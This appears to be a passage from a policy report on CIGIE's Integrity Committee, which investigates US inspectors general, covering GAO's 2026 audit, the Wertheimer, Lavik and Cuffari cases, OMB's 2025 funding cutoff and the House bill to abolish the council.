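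Managers at these two offices can supervise investigators more easily because the investigators work for them. The managers can ask for progress reports and assign more staff if a case stalls. But GAO did not report how long the offices' investigations take, so the comparison does not show that in-house units are faster. The Agriculture Department's OIG is also less open than the committee because it does not post its reports.

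The Defense Department's OIG is the more useful comparison because it, too, hands some investigations to others. It reviews those investigations for quality and impartiality, and it tells whistleblowers when it cannot finish within 180 days. The committee could copy both practices without hiring more investigators.

A more ambitious reform would give CIGIE its own small investigative team. The $1.3 million that CIGIE planned for reimbursements would probably pay for a handful of people, who would build up experience that is now spread among many offices. Their jobs would depend on a council whose members they might have to investigate. Current investigators have a similar problem, because their own IG sits on that council with the subject or the subject's boss. The workload may be a bigger difficulty, since a team large enough for a busy year might have little to do in a quiet one.

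### What CIGIE has promised

GAO made eight recommendations. Cheryl Mason, the Veterans Affairs IG who chairs CIGIE, agreed with all of them "in principle" in a letter of April 16, 2026:

| GAO's recommendation | CIGIE's response |
|---|---|
| Have a lawyer check complaints marked as frivolous and record the conclusion | Will update the committee's internal procedures |
| Meet the deadlines for reviewing cases | Will try to agree on procedures with the Justice Department and the Office of Special Counsel, whose staff it does not control |
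| Record recusals and other required details in case summaries | Will include recusals, but says that the minutes already recorded two of the three missing ones and that the third belonged to another case |
| Monitor the 30-day updates to Congress | Will update the internal procedures |
| Oversee assisting OIGs better | Will review the memorandum of understanding and change it where appropriate |
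| Require detailed bills | Is developing a standard form |
| Document the approval of bills | Will set out who reviews and approves them |
| Rule on every allegation, distinguish partial from full substantiation, and explain any disagreement with the investigators | Will do all three, and has introduced fact-only reports |

The standard billing form is easy to introduce and easy for GAO to check. The promise on partial findings reverses the position the committee's lawyers had defended. The response on oversight of assisting OIGs is the vaguest, although GAO's findings on that point were among its most serious. Mason pointed to the existing requirement that a senior official at the assisting OIG check the draft report, which means the office reviews its own work.

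Mason blamed many of the committee's difficulties on its structure. Its six members rotate and have full-time jobs elsewhere, and its small permanent staff cannot give orders to another OIG's investigators. This explains much of the delay, but not why the committee failed to send Congress updates that its own staff could have written, or why it overruled investigators without giving reasons.

GAO's audit grew out of allegations that the committee was too hard on Joseph Cuffari, the Homeland Security IG, by selectively investigating complaints against him. According to *Who's Watching the Watchdogs?* in The Daily Signal, the conservative news site reported the allegations in June 2024. House Republicans asked for the audit that September. GAO did not assess the merits of individual cases, so it neither confirmed nor refuted the allegations.

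The same lawmakers wrote to Mason on July 1, 2026, after GAO published its report. They asked for a list of CIGIE's actions and a detailed plan by July 15, and said they were considering whether to take the duty to investigate away from CIGIE (House Oversight Committee, 2026). The letter refers to "the five investigations completed" between October 2020 and March 2025, but the Integrity Committee completed 15. Three weeks later, supporters of a House bill to abolish CIGIE also cited GAO's audit (Newhouse, 2026).

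On July 31, 2026, GAO still listed all eight recommendations as open. It updates the list only after confirming what an agency has done, so CIGIE may have made changes that GAO had not yet checked.

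## What happens after a finding of misconduct

The Integrity Committee can only recommend discipline. The appointing authority, who is either the President or the agency head, decides whether to impose it. The committee also sends its report to the chair of CIGIE and the congressional committees that oversee the agency, and other members of Congress can request it. The statute sets no deadline for the appointing authority to act on the report. The appointing authority may dismiss the IG, order a lesser penalty, or do nothing.

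The Integrity Committee keeps a case open until the appointing authority reports a decision, then publishes a summary. As CIGIE chair, Lerner (2021) sent the President two such summaries for fiscal 2021, both about senior staff. An official at the National Archives' OIG had prepared tax returns in the office, at least once for an Archives employee who paid for it, and chose to retire. An official at the Labor Department's OIG had changed the weights in two performance plans, including their own, without permission. The appointing official suspended that person for 15 days and moved them to a narrower job.

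The IG, or an acting IG if the post is vacant, decides on discipline for OIG staff. No one else may hire, fire or punish them. This rule protects the office from its agency, but it can also leave one subject of an investigation in charge of disciplining another.

### A resignation at the housing finance agency

Laura Wertheimer was the inspector general of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. President Obama nominated her, and the Senate confirmed her in 2014. Republicans in Congress later investigated her management of the office, and some of her staff cooperated with them.

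The Integrity Committee's case dated from fiscal 2018, and the committee reported to President Biden on April 14, 2021, two and a half to three and a half years later. It found that Wertheimer had abused her authority. According to The Hill's *Report finds federal housing agency official 'abused her authority'*, it also found that she had fostered "a culture of abuse and intimidation" aimed at employees who had helped the congressional investigation. The committee concluded that her misconduct warranted considering discipline "up to and including removal". In *Watchdogs to Biden*, Foster called this a "very rare recommendation", since IGs tend to defer to one another.

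Two weeks later, Republican senators Ron Johnson and Charles Grassley sent Biden a letter quoting the committee's recommendation and asking him to remove her (Sen. Ron Johnson's office, *Johnson, Grassley Call for Removal of FHFA Inspector General*, 2021). In May, the White House was still considering what to do, and her lawyer called her "a superlative IG" (Government Executive, *White House Is Reviewing Recommendation to Fire Housing Finance Inspector General*, 2021).

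Wertheimer announced her resignation on June 29, eleven weeks after the committee's letter. Biden had dismissed the agency's director, Mark Calabria, the week before, and she wrote that the President should be able to fill both posts with his own nominees. She did not give the findings as a reason. *Housing inspector general resigns amid pressure after scathing report* (The Hill, 2021) noted that she resigned a day after The Hill reported growing pressure for her removal. Calabria's dismissal may explain why she left that week, but she had stayed through the change of President in January, so the committee's report probably had a good deal to do with her decision to leave.

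Her chief counsel resigned the following January. The committee also continued another case about her office, number 971, which was still open three months after she announced she would leave. When an official resigns, the appointing authority no longer has to decide what action to take, but the committee can still finish its work.

### A suspension at the futures regulator

Roy Lavik had spent more than 30 years as IG of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets. He had a staff of seven, and the commissioners were his appointing authority.

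The case against Lavik began in fiscal 2019, and the Federal Communications Commission's OIG investigated it for the committee. According to CIGIE's *Investigation of CFTC IG A. Roy Lavik and DIG Judith A. Ringle*, one allegation was that Lavik and Ringle, his deputy, had deliberately named witnesses and complainants in OIG reports, in some cases after those people had asked to remain anonymous because they feared retaliation. On February 13, 2023, more than three years after the case began, the committee reported that Lavik had grossly mismanaged his office by promoting "a climate of non-compliance with professional oversight standards". It also found that Ringle had wrongfully disclosed whistleblowers' identities.

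The finding of gross mismanagement partly concerned the office's standards of work, which peer review usually covers. It shows that the Integrity Committee can make findings about poor professional work when an IG encourages it.

In early May the CFTC told Congress that it was putting Lavik on "non-duty status", which barred him from working as IG while the commissioners considered what else to do. The vote was 3–0, according to press reports quoted in OffshoreAlert's *Stephen Obie v. CFTC* (2023), a complaint by a lawyer in Lavik's office who sued the agency over what he called an illegal gag order on the suspended IG. Lavik retired on June 16, four months after the committee's report, and the CFTC never had to decide whether to remove him.

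#### The chairman's complaint

The CFTC also had a reason unrelated to the report to want Lavik gone. In May 2022 its chairman, Rostin Behnam, had written to Lavik about a meeting at which Ringle and an OIG investigator pressed the agency's acting general counsel to approve three hiring requests, one of which would have let the OIG promote that investigator. The investigator had implied that a refusal could lead the OIG to act against the agency. Behnam wanted Lavik to send the matter to the Integrity Committee. Lavik replied by describing his office's ongoing investigation of Behnam and members of Behnam's staff.

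The committee took up the complaint as a new case and asked the OIG of the Export-Import Bank, the government's export credit agency, to investigate. The OIG found no evidence that Lavik had done wrong but concluded that Ringle had abused her authority by keeping the investigator involved after she acknowledged his conflict of interest. In CIGIE's *Report of Findings for Integrity Committee Case 22-057* (2023), the committee accepted the finding on Lavik but rejected the one on Ringle. She had argued that her email acknowledged only "an appearance issue". The committee noted that federal rules let employees help to create a post they may later apply for, as long as they do not recommend who should fill it.

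Without the earlier report, Lavik's suspension would have looked much like retaliation, because he had been investigating the agency's chairman. The report gave Congress an account of Lavik's conduct from people the chairman did not control. The Congressional Research Service made this argument in May 2023, writing that a completed report may help Congress judge whether the CFTC's response undermined the IG's independence. The findings show that the commissioners had a legitimate ground for the suspension, though they do not prove that the commissioners acted on it.

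The new case also shows where the time goes in a fairly quick investigation:

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the complaint to the request for an assisting OIG's help | June 14 to August 10, 2022 | 57 |
| From the request to the draft report | August 10, 2022 to April 25, 2023 | 258 |
| Responses from the subjects and the committee's decision | April 25 to September 28, 2023 | 156 |
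| **Total** | | **471** |

The committee took five months after it received the draft. The subjects' responses account for only part of that time, as their deadline was extended from two weeks to four. When the committee cleared Lavik of this set of allegations, he had been retired for more than three months.

#### The deputy

Ringle's position remained unsettled after Lavik retired. In a July letter, Grassley (2023) asked the CFTC's acting IG what discipline Ringle would face. He cited findings that she had compromised the identities of whistleblowers and witnesses at least three times without their consent, approved payment to a consultant who produced no work, and used Lavik's password to perform official actions in a government system.

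Only the IG could discipline her. For the first months after the report, the IG was Lavik, whom the committee had also found at fault in the case. An acting IG then took over that responsibility. In late September, more than seven months after the finding, the OIG had still not decided whether to take any action against her.

### The Homeland Security inspector general

Joseph Cuffari has been the Department of Homeland Security's IG since 2019. President Trump nominated him, and the Senate confirmed him unanimously. His deputy, Jennifer Costello, and other employees accused him of delaying a report on the department's failure to keep track of families it had separated at the border, and he accused them of undermining him. His office paid the law firm WilmerHale about $1.4 million to investigate Costello and two colleagues.

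The Integrity Committee began investigating in fiscal 2021 and asked the Transportation Department's OIG to do the work. It reported to Biden on October 2, 2024. Cuffari had already complained about the investigation in May 2021, so it lasted at least three years and four months. POGO's *DHS Watchdog Repeatedly Misled Congress, Federal Probe Finds* summarises the committee's letter and the 187-page report. The committee's main findings were that Cuffari had:

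- abused his authority by starting the law firm's investigation in retaliation for whistleblowing, for which the committee saw "clear circumstantial evidence"
- grossly wasted public money on it, when the committee's staff had offered to help him find another OIG with no interest in the outcome
- tried to influence the investigation for his own benefit, while telling Congress that he was a "mere witness"
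- misled the Senate before his confirmation by not telling it that he had known he was under investigation when he left his previous job, at another OIG

The committee also found that Costello had wrongfully resisted Cuffari's leadership, in part by disparaging him to staff, but it did not substantiate the other allegations against her. It found no merit in the allegations against her two colleagues. Cuffari's office had paid Costello $1.17 million in 2023 to settle her retaliation claim, which brought the public cost of the dispute to more than $2.5 million, not counting the Integrity Committee's investigation.

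The Integrity Committee recommended "appropriate action, up to and including removal", nearly the same words it had used about Wertheimer. The next day two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Bennie Thompson, called on Biden to remove Cuffari (House Oversight Democrats, *Ranking Members Raskin and Thompson Call for Removal of Inspector General Cuffari*, 2024). The reporter Moira Warburton wrote that James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, attacked the council instead. In December Government Executive (2024) found no sign that the White House would act.

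Biden was evidently willing to dismiss an IG. In March 2024 he fired Martin Dickman of the Railroad Retirement Board after a CIGIE investigation, and Gail Ennis, the Social Security Administration's IG, resigned two months later while CIGIE was still investigating her office, according to the Washington Examiner's *How an obscure government group could cause a major stir*. But the report on Cuffari arrived a month before a presidential election, and many Republicans already considered the case political. Biden may have judged that dismissing a Trump appointee then would cause more trouble than it was worth.

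The length of the investigation made it easier for Biden to put off a decision about Cuffari. When a reporter asked in 2022 whether Biden would remove him, the president's press secretary replied that the matter was still under investigation. If the committee had finished within the statutory 217 days, even counting from May 2021, Biden would have had the report by the end of 2021, with three years of his term left.

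Trump kept Cuffari when he returned to office in January 2025. In 2026, Cuffari's office reported that the department had dropped long-standing training safeguards to hire immigration officers quickly. The Los Angeles Times article *Watchdog finds ICE ‘weakened officer readiness’ by sharply cutting training* (2026) called the report "a withering rebuke" of a central part of Trump's deportation plans. The report is evidence against the suspicion that Cuffari kept his job because he was compliant, but not about whether he retaliated against his staff in 2020.

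| | Laura Wertheimer | Roy Lavik | Joseph Cuffari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointing authority | President | The CFTC's commissioners | President |
| Main allegations | Abusing staff who had helped Congress | Mismanaging the office and exposing whistleblowers | Retaliating against whistleblowers, wasting money and misleading Congress |
| Start | Fiscal 2018 | Fiscal 2019 | Fiscal 2021 |
| Report | April 2021 | February 2023 | October 2024 |
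| Finding | Substantiated | Substantiated, but not in a later case | Substantiated |
| Result | Announced resignation 11 weeks later | Suspended after about three months and retired after four | Still in office in 2026 |

The findings were serious in all three cases, so the differences in outcome probably have more to do with politics. A Democratic President had appointed Wertheimer, Republican senators were pressing another Democratic President to remove her, and neither party had much reason to defend her. Lavik's commissioners were in a separate dispute with him. Cuffari had influential defenders in Congress, and the President who received the report was about to leave office.

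### Did the committee pursue Cuffari selectively?

Cuffari's supporters argue that the committee targeted him because of his politics or his work. The Daily Signal connects the allegations of selective investigation to his many reports on problems with the Biden administration's border policies. In August 2024 Senators Ron Johnson and Rick Scott wrote that unnamed whistleblowers believed the investigation was "politically motivated" and meant to obstruct that work.

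The dates do not fit this version of the charge. POGO's *A Watchdog’s War on Oversight* notes that the investigation began more than a year before Cuffari issued any of the border reports the senators listed. The IG whose office conducted the investigation was also a Trump appointee. POGO is not neutral; it had been asking Biden to remove Cuffari since April 2022. But anyone can check the dates.

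A more serious criticism concerns the committee's decision in late 2019 not to investigate certain complaints against Cuffari or his complaints against Costello and her two colleagues. It later took up the dispute. In May 2024, nine House Republicans called the refusal to investigate Cuffari's complaints a "dereliction" of duty. Cuffari told Congress that CIGIE was punishing him because the law firm's findings against his former staff had "displeased" the council.

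Kevin Winters, the Amtrak IG who then chaired the committee, answered Senator Josh Hawley's questions about the reversal. He wrote that a closed complaint may still have merit, and that the committee may investigate later if new complaints bring new information. This is a reasonable general policy, but his answer did not identify what had changed in Cuffari's case. The committee said it could not discuss the details of an open investigation and offered to brief Congress once the report was public.

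Records from Cuffari's litigation show that the committee closed most of the complaints against him after asking for his response. In 2022 it began another investigation, into his delay in telling Congress about the Secret Service's deleted text messages and into an unpublished report on sexual misconduct in the department. That investigation seems to have ended in 2024 without a public result. When POGO asked about it, a spokesperson said only that a matter might have been combined with others, referred elsewhere or closed.

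Other critics thought the committee was too lenient. Government Executive's *The IG Council Has Confirmed That It Is Investigating Homeland Security Watchdog* (2022) quotes a report from that October in which POGO argued that the committee was "failing in its mission to hold inspectors general accountable for bad behavior".

Criticism from both directions does not show that the committee is fair. A proper test of selective treatment would compare how often the committee investigated similar complaints against IGs appointed by Presidents of different parties. GAO has not published such a comparison, and apparently no one else has either. The Wertheimer case at least shows that the committee would recommend considering the removal of a Democratic President's appointee while a Democrat was in the White House.

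The committee's findings could still be correct even if it had been quicker to investigate Cuffari than to investigate someone else. The spending on the law firm and his written answers to the Senate are documented. His motive is more debatable because the committee inferred it from circumstances.

### The lawsuits

Cuffari and his co-plaintiffs also sued in the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia, alleging that the committee had "endlessly harassed" him for three years with baseless inquiries. In November 2023 Judge Rossie Alston dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged any harm, as Government Executive's *Judge tosses IG’s lawsuit alleging harassment by oversight body investigating him* (2023) reports. The committee's lack of power may protect it here, because it is harder to show an injury from a body that can only investigate and advise than from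 one that can dismiss people.

A new suit followed in late June 2024, a few weeks after the committee sent Cuffari its draft report. In the two suits, the plaintiffs argued that the committee's structure was unconstitutional, that its findings could damage the reputations of Cuffari and two aides, and that the committee was breaking the law by not following procedures for transparency and public participation. Much of the committee's work is discussing whistleblowers' complaints, which would be hard to do in public.

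The Justice Department and the committee replied in court filings that a win for the plaintiffs "would significantly hinder, if not altogether prevent" investigations of any IG. The committee still issued its report that October despite the suit.

Under the constitutional argument, only the President could hold an IG such as Cuffari to account. A federal official who had worked for Cuffari objected that this would also take away the President's means of finding out what the IG had done. The objection seems right, because a President has no other regular source of evidence about an IG's conduct that is independent of both the agency and the White House.

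Resisting an investigation can be worthwhile even if the lawsuits fail. The committee has said that litigation slows its work. In 2023 it reported that, in a case involving Cuffari, an official accused of misconduct could not answer its questions because the official's own OIG had not given permission. Since 2021 the committee has been able to make an additional finding of wrongdoing against an IG who obstructs it, a rule that a senior lawyer in Cuffari's office fought. But such a finding leads only to another recommendation. Glenn Fine, a former IG at the Justice and Defense Departments, worried that heavy criticism could make the committee wary of some cases.

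### The removals of January 2025

In the first week of his second term, Trump removed at least 17 IGs from nearly every cabinet department, notifying them by email. American Oversight, an advocacy group that opposes the removals, reports in *A Bill to Abolish Watchdog Group Is Making Its Way Through Congress* (2026) that CIGIE's chair wrote to the White House's director of presidential personnel that the removals were legally insufficient because Congress had not received the required 30 days' notice or a specific reason for each one. The group also says Trump later dismissed other IGs in retaliation for their oversight of his administration.

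The removals do not appear to have followed Integrity Committee findings. The White House gave Congress no specific reasons, so it cited no finding against any of the 17. There were also few to cite, because the committee completed only 15 investigations between October 2020 and March 2025, although about 468 people fell under its authority in fiscal 2021 alone. At least seven of the 15 concerned the OIGs at the housing finance agency, the CFTC, the National Archives, the Labor Department and Homeland Security. None of those seven produced a finding against an IG whom Trump removed that week. The Labor Department case was about a subordinate, and Wertheimer and Lavik had already left office.

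That leaves at most eight investigations from the period that could have been about one of the 17, and the committee did not substantiate every allegation it investigated. An earlier finding against one of the 17 is possible, but it would be unlikely to explain a mass dismissal.

Cuffari was the only IG known to have an unresolved recommendation that the President consider removing him, but he kept his job. If the White House had used the committee's findings to choose whom to dismiss, he would have been the obvious candidate. Trump may have agreed with the House Republicans who thought the case against Cuffari was political, or he may not have considered the findings.

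A clean record did not protect the others from dismissal, nor did it protect Steve Linick at the State Department in 2020. The committee cleared him of an allegation after he had already lost his post. The committee's report on Lavik gave Congress grounds to accept a suspension. A report can also give Congress grounds to object to a dismissal, but only if the committee has investigated the person. Most IGs have never been investigated, so when a President dismisses them, Congress has no report to compare with his reasons.

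### Should the findings bind anyone?

Congress could give the committee the power to suspend or remove an IG. Cuffari would then probably have lost his post in 2024. But his supporters' complaint about selective treatment would also have been far more serious, because six officials, four of them fellow IGs, would have removed someone the President had chosen and the Senate confirmed. A committee that takes three years to reach a decision, and that has sometimes overruled its investigators without explanation, is not ready for that power. A President who wanted to control the IGs would also have a strong reason to influence who sits on the committee.

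A smaller change would be to require the President or agency head to answer each substantiated finding in writing, within perhaps 60 days, and send Congress the answer. Biden would have had to explain in December 2024 why he was keeping Cuffari, and the CFTC's acting IG would have had to explain the delay over Ringle, but neither would have had to dismiss anyone. The rule would not have helped the 17 IGs, because the law already required the White House to give reasons for removing them, and the White House gave none.

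## Who controls the council's money, leadership and survival

The President can ignore the Integrity Committee's findings, and his Office of Management and Budget (OMB) can stop the committee from making any. In October 2025, OMB closed CIGIE for 48 days by refusing to let it spend money it already had. In July 2026, a House committee approved a bill that would abolish CIGIE and give much of its work to OMB.

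### How CIGIE gets its money

CIGIE runs mainly on contributions from its members. Each OIG contributes from its own budget and must identify and justify the amount in its budget request to Congress. CIGIE keeps the contributions and the tuition fees from its training courses in a revolving fund, where the money does not expire at the end of the fiscal year. According to GAO, the fund began fiscal 2025 with $23.8 million, of which CIGIE allocated $1.3 million, about 5 percent, to the Integrity Committee.

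Funding through member contributions protects CIGIE from any single agency. If an agency head managed to cut the budget of an IG who had caused embarrassment, CIGIE would lose at most one contribution out of more than 70. Members also pay in advance, so CIGIE can keep working when Congress fails to pass spending bills on time.

But CIGIE, like other executive agencies, cannot spend the money in its account until OMB "apportions" it, which means deciding how much the agency may spend in a given period or on a given purpose. This process is meant to stop agencies from using up a year's money too early. Federal law forbids an agency to spend more than OMB has apportioned, so OMB can close an agency that has money in its account by apportioning nothing.

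### The cutoff of autumn 2025

On September 27, 2025, CIGIE told four House and Senate committees that OMB had made a "policy decision" not to apportion it any money for the fiscal year starting four days later. CIGIE said it would have to "cease our statutorily mandated functions and furlough 25 permanent employees", according to *Trump administration moves to defund inspector general watchdog group*, a Washington Post story in the Daily Herald.

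The rest of the government also shut down on October 1, for 43 days, because Congress had not passed its spending bills. CIGIE closed for a different reason. It had roughly $28 million in its fund throughout, the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) said in a lawsuit that December (CREW (2025)).

CIGIE furloughed its staff, stopped its training and suspended the Integrity Committee. It also turned off Oversight.gov, the public library of OIG reports, and more than two dozen websites and hotlines that it ran for individual offices. Visitors to Oversight.gov saw the notice "Due to a lack of apportionment of funds, this website is currently unavailable." According to a Senate Commerce Committee letter to OMB, 28 offices lost their hotline and whistleblower forms, including those at the National Science Foundation and the Federal Trade Commission. Some legislative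 branch IGs, who oversee Congress's own agencies, also depended on CIGIE's services, and House Administration Committee Democrats (2025) complained to the leaders of both chambers about the effects.

The closure probably did more harm to the Integrity Committee than to peer review. OIGs review one another with their own staff, and CIGIE mainly supplies the schedule and the guides, while the committee relies on CIGIE's employees to sort its complaints and on CIGIE's money to reimburse the offices that investigate for it.

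#### OMB's reason

When reporters asked about the decision, OMB said that IGs were "corrupt, partisan, and in some cases, have lied to the public" and that it would no longer fund this corruption. It gave no evidence. CBS News reported that Mark Greenblatt, a former CIGIE chair, suspected OMB was punishing the council for investigating an IG whom Trump had appointed in his first term. OMB did not give that reason. Greenblatt's description of the IG fits Joseph Cuffari.

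Even if OMB was right about the IGs, its remedy was odd, because the 72 offices kept their budgets while the one committee that takes complaints about corrupt or partisan IGs had to stop work. Representative James Walkinshaw, a Democrat, asked OMB how federal employees would now report an IG and who would keep peer reviews going (Walkinshaw (2025)).

#### Objections from both parties

Senators Susan Collins and Charles Grassley, Republicans who had championed the 2008 law that created CIGIE, asked OMB to explain its decision and reverse it (Collins and Grassley, 2025). They said the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee had not received its money either, and warned that any harm would be "solely due to OMB's decision not to apportion available funds", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Halts Funding for Federal Watchdog Council*. James Comer, the Republican chairman of the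 House Oversight Committee, also voiced concern, though ten months later he led the effort to abolish the council. Bogardus (2025), in *Trump faces GOP pushback over axing watchdog council*, described such concern as rare for Comer.

Democrats Robert Garcia and Jamie Raskin called on OMB to release the money and to hand over its internal documents on the decision by October 24 (Garcia and Raskin 2025).

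#### A partial restart

OMB released nearly $4.3 million on November 18, about a sixth of the balance of CIGIE's fund. Six days earlier, Congress had ended the government shutdown with a law that also barred layoffs until the end of January. OMB allowed CIGIE to use the money only for salaries, expenses and payments required by law, and began a review of the council's programmes.

Since then OMB has apportioned part of the fund one quarter at a time, in January, March and June 2026. In CREW's *Letter in opposition to H.R. 9725* (2026), the group compared how much CIGIE had committed to spend in each year:

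| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of January | More than $8.8 million | $3.2 million |
| By the end of May | More than $12.7 million | Less than $8.8 million |

The 48 days of closure account for some of the gap, but CIGIE was still well behind in May, six months after it reopened.

Quarterly funding is a particular problem for the Integrity Committee. The shortest investigation GAO examined took 14 months, so a similar one today would need OMB to release money four or five times. An OIG already reluctant to lend investigators has another reason to refuse if CIGIE cannot promise to reimburse it in a later quarter.

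The committee still received 1,508 complaints between October 2025 and March 2026, according to CREW, and forwarded 41 for review, almost the same proportion as in the years GAO studied. The committee's chair told Congress that some investigations were late because OIGs had lost staff as agencies cut spending in line with the administration's priorities. The executive branch can therefore slow an investigation of an IG by shrinking the OIGs that conduct it, without cutting CIGIE's fund.

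### Who leads the council

If CIGIE's elected chair is an establishment IG, the President can remove the chair by dismissing that person as an IG. Hannibal Ware, the IG of the Small Business Administration, was chair when Trump dismissed him and at least 16 other IGs in January 2025.

The council's vice chair must come from a different class of IG than the chair. This rule gave the council some protection, because Tammy Hull of the Postal Service, whose IG answers to its governors, became acting chair. Trump could not dismiss Hull directly, and Hull led CIGIE until April 2026 (Newhouse 2026, *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis*). The rule could not protect the council's money, which OMB cut off during that period.

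Cheryl Mason, the current chair, became the Veterans Affairs IG after Trump dismissed Michael Missal from the post. She has defended the Integrity Committee's purpose, telling GAO that "it is critical that a mechanism exists" to hold IGs to account.

A President can gradually change who runs CIGIE by filling IG posts. CREW counted 29 vacancies among 72 posts at the end of 2025 and the same number in July 2026. It also noted that several newly confirmed IGs had worked in Trump's administration, some of them at the agencies they now audit. CIGIE's members choose the chair, who appoints four of the Integrity Committee's six members. With enough appointments, a President could therefore eventually give his choices a majority on the committee that judges them, without breaking any rule. IGs appointed by agencies also vote, which would slow the process.

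### The bill to abolish CIGIE

Representative Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, sponsored H.R. 9725, the Restoring Integrity and Efficiency to Inspector General Oversight Act. The bill reached the House in July 2026, but its draft is dated May 8, 2025 (Higgins (2025), in *Restoring Integrity and Efficiency to Inspector General Oversight Act of 2025*). Higgins therefore wanted to abolish CIGIE a year before GAO's audit of the Integrity Committee gave supporters better evidence for doing so.

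The committee worked from a replacement text dated July 20, 2026, by Comer (2026), in *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9725*. It would abolish the council one year after the bill became law and divide up its functions:

| Function | Now | Under Comer's text |
|---|---|---|
| Audit standards | Comptroller General | Comptroller General |
| Inspection standards | CIGIE | OMB Director |
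| Standards for a skilled OIG workforce | CIGIE | OMB Director |
| Disputes between OIGs over who should do a piece of work | CIGIE | OMB Director |
| Oversight.gov | CIGIE | OMB Director |
| Training | CIGIE | Federal Law Enforcement Training Centers, with OMB |
| Recommending candidates for IG posts | CIGIE | Nobody |
| Organising peer reviews | CIGIE | Nobody |
| Investigating noncriminal misconduct by IGs | Integrity Committee | Nobody |

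The last three rows follow from a single sentence, under which every CIGIE function that the bill does not transfer comes to an end.

Peer review would survive in some form, because the law would still require OIGs to have their audit work reviewed by another federal audit body, and the Yellow Book would still call for a review every three years. But nobody would be responsible for drawing up the schedule, updating the checklists or stopping two offices from reviewing each other, though the offices could organise this voluntarily. Nobody would be required to settle a dispute like the one between SIGAR and the pension insurer's OIG, since OMB's new role in disputes covers only work that falls to more than one OIG.

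Without the council, the Integrity Committee would disappear. Prosecutors could still pursue crimes by IGs, and the Office of Special Counsel could still take up retaliation against staff, but nobody outside the OIG would have a specific duty to investigate an IG for gross waste or abuse of authority. Complainants would have to turn to Congress, the President or the agency head, and an agency head might welcome a reason to investigate an IG.

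Complaints already before the Integrity Committee might also lapse. Comer's text preserves proceedings pending before any office it transfers, but it does not transfer the committee, so open investigations would probably end when the committee does.

Any money left in CIGIE's fund would go to the Federal Law Enforcement Training Centers, part of the Department of Homeland Security. CIGIE's employees would lose their federal jobs unless they moved with a transferred function. The President, rather than CIGIE's chair, would choose the head of the pandemic committee.

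Comer's version gives OMB more power than Higgins's draft did. Higgins had the Comptroller General, who works for Congress, write the inspection standards, and did not provide for Oversight.gov. Comer gave both to the OMB Director. But for three legislative branch offices, Comer's text gives some of CIGIE's role in setting standards to the Comptroller General, which would keep Congress's own watchdogs further from OMB than the executive branch's.

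The Oversight Committee approved the bill shortly before the August recess. As of September 24, House leaders had not scheduled a floor vote, according to American Oversight's *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026). Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

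### The sponsors' case

Comer argued that CIGIE had stopped doing what Congress created it for. In the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up*, he called it "a bureaucratic mess" that wanted more power, and said some IGs could not get the help they needed from it to investigate waste. Higgins objected mainly to the Integrity Committee. He described its members as "biased actors with a partisan alignment" and said the committee had unlawfully expanded its jurisdiction and operated contrary to the Constitution.

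Republicans on the committee had been complaining about the Integrity Committee since August 2021, when Representative Jody Hice wrote to its chair. Higgins wrote to CIGIE in May 2023, and a subcommittee held a hearing in 2024. In their letter of July 1, 2026, Comer, Higgins and two colleagues cited almost five years of concern about the committee's "opacity and failures", along with GAO's findings.

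GAO confirmed many of the complaints about delays and missing explanations. The evidence of partisan bias is much weaker, given the committee's recommendation on Wertheimer, an Obama appointee. Higgins described the committee as four IGs chosen by CIGIE's chair, but it also includes members from the FBI and the Office of Government Ethics.

The bill would not fix the problems GAO found. A committee that takes three years to report on an IG is a poor safeguard, but if Congress abolishes it without naming a successor, some complaints will go uninvestigated. Congress could have given another body the duty to investigate, an option the sponsors' letter left open.

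### The opponents' case

Fifteen former IGs, including three who had chaired CIGIE, opposed the bill in a July 22, 2026, letter to the committee, published by POGO (2026). They had served under Presidents of both parties. They accepted that the system could improve but argued that Congress should strengthen the present structure. In their view, agencies need neutral reviewers without political loyalties, and Congress relies on the facts those reviewers supply.

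The six watchdog groups behind a second letter, listed in CREW's *Oversight committee should reject legislation abolishing CIGIE*, pointed out that the OMB Director works under the President's direction and that OMB lacks experience setting standards for independent audits. They urged Congress to supervise CIGIE's response to GAO and to examine how OMB had restricted CIGIE's funding. American Oversight added that OMB knows little about law enforcement, although many OIGs employ armed agents.

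POGO's *Don't Put Independent Watchdog Office Under White House Control* illustrates the conflict of interest with an IG who investigates whether OMB unlawfully withheld an agency's money. Under the bill, it says, OMB could settle any dispute over which OIG has jurisdiction, set the government's oversight priorities and shape the workforce of the office investigating it. OMB could not order the IG to drop the case, because the bill does not change that part of the Inspector General Act. But an IG who expects OMB to decide the next dispute has a reason to be careful when investigating it.

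The bill's sponsors could fairly argue that a role for OMB need not end IGs' independence, because an OMB official chaired the IGs' councils from 1981 until 2008 and IGs did plenty of independent work in those years. But IGs then had their own councils, which wrote standards and ran a committee on misconduct. The bill would leave them with no council and give much of its work to OMB, which publicly called IGs corrupt in 2025.

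### Independent of each agency, dependent on the executive

No single agency head can cut off the council's money or choose its chair, but all the agencies belong to an executive branch led by the President. OMB can withhold the council's money, and the President can dismiss many of its members, appoint their successors and ignore its findings about them. Having members from 70 agencies instead of ten therefore does little to protect the council from a hostile President.

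Most IGs' findings probably never bring them into conflict with the White House. The council's weakness matters when an IG investigates something the President cares about, or when the President wants to protect an IG from investigation. Otherwise a President can leave the council alone, as most have since 2008, so its first 17 years were not much of a test.

In September 2026 a panel of former CIGIE leaders recommended several reforms intended to preserve the IGs' independence, according to Newhouse. The events of 2025 also suggest a narrow change, in which Congress would let CIGIE spend its fund without waiting for OMB to apportion it. Federal law already lets the US International Trade Commission apportion its own money. POGO's earlier proposal that Congress fund CIGIE directly would not have prevented the October 2025 cutoff, because CIGIE had enough money but lacked permission to spend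 it, and OMB apportions direct appropriations too.

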